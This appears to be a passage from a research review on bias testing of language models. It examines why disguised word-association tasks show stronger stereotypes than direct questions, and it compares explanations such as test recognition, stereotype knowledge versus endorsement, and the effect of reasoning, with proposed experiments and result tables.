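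The added phrase mentions both gender bias and a test, so researchers can't tell from it which one matters. They could separate the two by adding "Vocabulary test:" to some prompts, a neutral remark about gender to others, both to a third set and neither to a fourth. If signs of a test matter on their own, "Vocabulary test:" should change the answers even though it doesn't mention gender. Bias tests differ from most other text, and a model could have learned to continue them differently without knowing that it is being tested. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models know this.

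This explanation also works only if direct items look more like tests than disguised ones do, and it isn't obvious that they do. One disguised task has the model write "Julia" or "Ben" after each of 14 words, which few people would ask of a chatbot. Vohra and Ravikiran's models described most comparisons of applicants with different hobbies as tests of fairness, so even an audit that mentions no social group can look like a test. Before comparing formats, researchers should have people and models judge how much each prompt resembles a test.

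### Knowing a stereotype without endorsing it

A model can pair "Ben" with "office" because it has learned the stereotype, or because it has identified two sets of words and sorts them by a rule, as many people seemed to do in Oldenhof and colleagues' word task. Either way, the answer doesn't show that the model thinks men belong in offices. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that larger base models give more stereotyped answers to disguised questions. This fits the first explanation, since larger models have generally learned more about the world, including its stereotypes.

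A high score can reflect knowledge of a stereotype alone, although researchers sometimes argue that it must reflect more. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) had models write debates in which one participant was labelled as an expert from a "stereotyped" region. In debates about terrorism in widely used languages, all four models gave this role to Arabs more than 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a model with no preference among groups. The paper treats this difference as evidence that the models do more than recognise the stereotype. But a model that merely knew the stereotype would also exceed 20%, because the label asks for a stereotyped group. The paper also reports that the chosen groups change with the language, which could equally reflect knowledge of different stereotypes in different languages. The paper suggests repeating the experiment with neutral labels such as "Expert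 A".

*Could you be wrong* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT completes a word association prompt and is then asked "could you be wrong?" The paper concludes from the reply that ChatGPT had interpreted the first prompt as calling for stereotypical answers. That is plausible, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of how it produced an answer, and this question prompts the model to look for a fault.

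The difference between giving an answer and predicting other people's answers is easier to see in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), by Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg. They showed abstract art and inkblots to people and to two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B. The models first described the images while playing a member of a group, such as a Republican. They then predicted what members of that group would see. Finally, both models guessed the group from the words in each answer, including their own answers.

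GPT-4o mini's guesses about the picture descriptions were right 50.5% of the time, about chance, when it had written them as a Republican or a Democrat. They were right 90.4% of the time when it had predicted what Republicans and Democrats would see. For people, the figures were 49.3% and 65.0%. The same model can therefore produce strong stereotypes on one question and almost none on a closely related one. Personality was an exception, because even introverts' and extroverts' own descriptions were fairly easy to tell apart. The difference remained when Llama guessed from the same answers (54.0% and 83.8%), although GPT-4o mini may also find its own stereotypes easy to recognise.

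Direct questions can also draw out stronger stereotypes than realistic tasks do. When Song and colleagues assigned models personas such as "right-wing" or "elderly", answers to the values questionnaires shifted by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.2 for the corresponding differences between people in a European survey. In realistic replies, the shifts were smaller and were not consistently related to the differences between people.

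### Asking what people commonly believe

A control question can measure knowledge separately. For the stereotype about managers, a study could ask three questions with the same answer options:

- Who is worse at managing people: women, men, or neither?
- Who do people commonly believe is worse at managing people: women, men, or neither?
- Who should lead the management workshop: Julia, Ben, or either?

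The first measures endorsement of the stereotype, the second measures knowledge of it, and the third is the disguised task. If the disguised task mainly measures knowledge, its scores should follow the answers about common beliefs, even among stereotypes the model rejects equally firmly. A well-known stereotype would then produce more biased choices than an obscure one.

Such a correlation would not settle whether the disguised task measures knowledge or attitudes, because models may absorb the best-known stereotypes as attitudes too. Every model may also give nearly the same answers to the question about common beliefs, in which case knowledge cannot explain why some models score higher than others on the disguised task. Some models may refuse to answer the question about common beliefs because it mentions a sensitive subject, so researchers would have to report refusals here as well.

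An invented stereotype would provide a stronger test. The prompt could describe a fictional country where many people believe that one of two groups is careless with money, and add that records show no difference between them. The model would do a word association task about the two groups. It would have no earlier attitude to either group, and the prompt would include evidence that the belief is false. If the model still paired the supposedly careless group with "debt" and "waste", that would show that a model can get a stereotyped score without endorsing the stereotype.

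To check whether a model sorts the words by a rule, researchers can count how many of its lists fit the stereotype perfectly. Suppose a model's average score is 0.8 on a list of 16 words, half for each group. Each word then fits the stereotype 90% of the time on average. If the model chose each name independently, at most 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of its lists would fit perfectly. A much higher share would suggest that the answers depend on each other, as they would if the model sorted the whole list at once. Giving the model one word per conversation would prevent this, so any bias that remained could not come from a rule for the list.

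### Room to reason

The usual word association prompt tells the model to write only the pairs, which leaves it no room to reason. If this causes the stereotyped answers, letting the model reason first should lower disguised scores more than direct scores and narrow the gap between them.

Apsel and Jones tested the disguised half of this prediction on 15 stereotypes. Reasoning sharply lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.1, as noted earlier, and the average was also much lower for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.13) than for GPT-4.1 without reasoning (0.41). The effect depended heavily on the topic:

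| Stereotype | GPT-4.1, no reasoning | o3, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | Claude, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and guilt | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Gender and career | 0.99 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Gender and power | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| Skin tone | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Weight | −0.22 | 0.19 | −0.13 | −0.72 |

The Claude comparison is cleaner because it uses the same model with reasoning on or off. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so the difference between them may have causes other than reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score hardly changed, although its score for age fell from 0.87 to 0.10.

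The lack of change in Llama 3.3 is harder to interpret. Llama has no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to the prompt but kept the instruction not to include any additional text. If Llama followed that instruction, it could not write out any reasoning. None of its 15 scores changed by more than 0.05, as one would expect if the two conditions were effectively the same.

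Apsel and Jones also tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is neutral in meaning but often appears near unpleasant words, as in "cause damage", while "restore" tends to appear near pleasant ones. Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant terms and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. When asked directly, they did not rate the two kinds of word significantly differently. However, with only four words of each kind, the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. The result suggests that direct and disguised answers can differ even when a model has no prejudice to hide.

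Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the models. A general lack of room to reason therefore can't be the whole explanation, since extra room should have weakened both kinds of association. The results fit better with an explanation in which the intermediate steps give a model a chance to recognize a sensitive topic and apply what it learned in training. The skin tone scores support this. The test uses the words "light" and "dark", which have ordinary meanings unrelated to people, and reasoning left the scores almost unchanged.

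### What a score that changes with reasoning measures

Reasoning is part of how the model produces answers, and in many products it is the normal mode, so the lower score with reasoning is not just a polished version of the model's real attitude. The score without reasoning reflects the model's default associations when it has to answer at once, while the score with reasoning also reflects whatever the intermediate steps add.

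The second score isn't necessarily fairer. With reasoning, Claude paired women's names with words such as "dominant" more often than men's, and it paired "fat" with pleasant words far more often than "thin". A score of −0.72 is further from neutral than −0.13. This looks more like overcorrection than the removal of bias. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models may be less biased or may only score lower on this task. They also cite research in which reasoning increased bias on some direct tests, and Marcuzzi and colleagues found an increase when models had to choose between two groups.

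A full test of the explanation would give direct and disguised items to the same models with and without reasoning. It would also need a control in which the model writes about something irrelevant for roughly the same length before answering. If this lowered the score as much as reasoning about the task did, the content of the reasoning would not explain the drop. To help separate the explanations, researchers could also check whether scores fall mainly in runs where the reasoning mentions a stereotype or a test, although the written steps may not fully record what caused the answer. Until such experiments exist, researchers should state the reasoning setting when they report a bias score, and companies should test a model in the setting its users will have.

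### Experiments that could separate the explanations

More than one explanation can apply to the same model, and their effects may overlap. For instance, reasoning might lower a disguised score only because it helps the model recognise the topic. The separate effects therefore need not add up to the gap, and the experiments below are most informative when researchers combine them on the same models and stereotypes.

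| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Deciding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the topic and gives the approved answer | Disguised bias falls when the topic becomes obvious, especially in trained models. Choices between equally offensive claims match disguised scores better than ratings do. | Add a sentence that identifies the groups without changing the meaning of any word, in both base and trained models. Compare ratings with matched pairs of claims. |
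| The prompt looks like a test | Answers change when a prompt looks more like a test, even if the added words say nothing about bias. | Add a neutral test label, a remark about the group, both or neither to the same item. |
| The disguised task measures knowledge of stereotypes or a sorting rule | Disguised scores follow answers about common beliefs. Models also reproduce invented stereotypes that the prompt calls false. Under a sorting rule, bias falls when words appear one at a time. | Ask about endorsement and common beliefs separately. Supply an invented stereotype. Compare whole lists with single words. |
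| The disguised task leaves less room for reasoning | Reasoning lowers disguised scores more than direct ones, and irrelevant writing of the same length does not. If lack of room is the whole cause, non-social associations fall too. | Test both formats with no reasoning, reasoning about the task and irrelevant writing. Include non-social words. |
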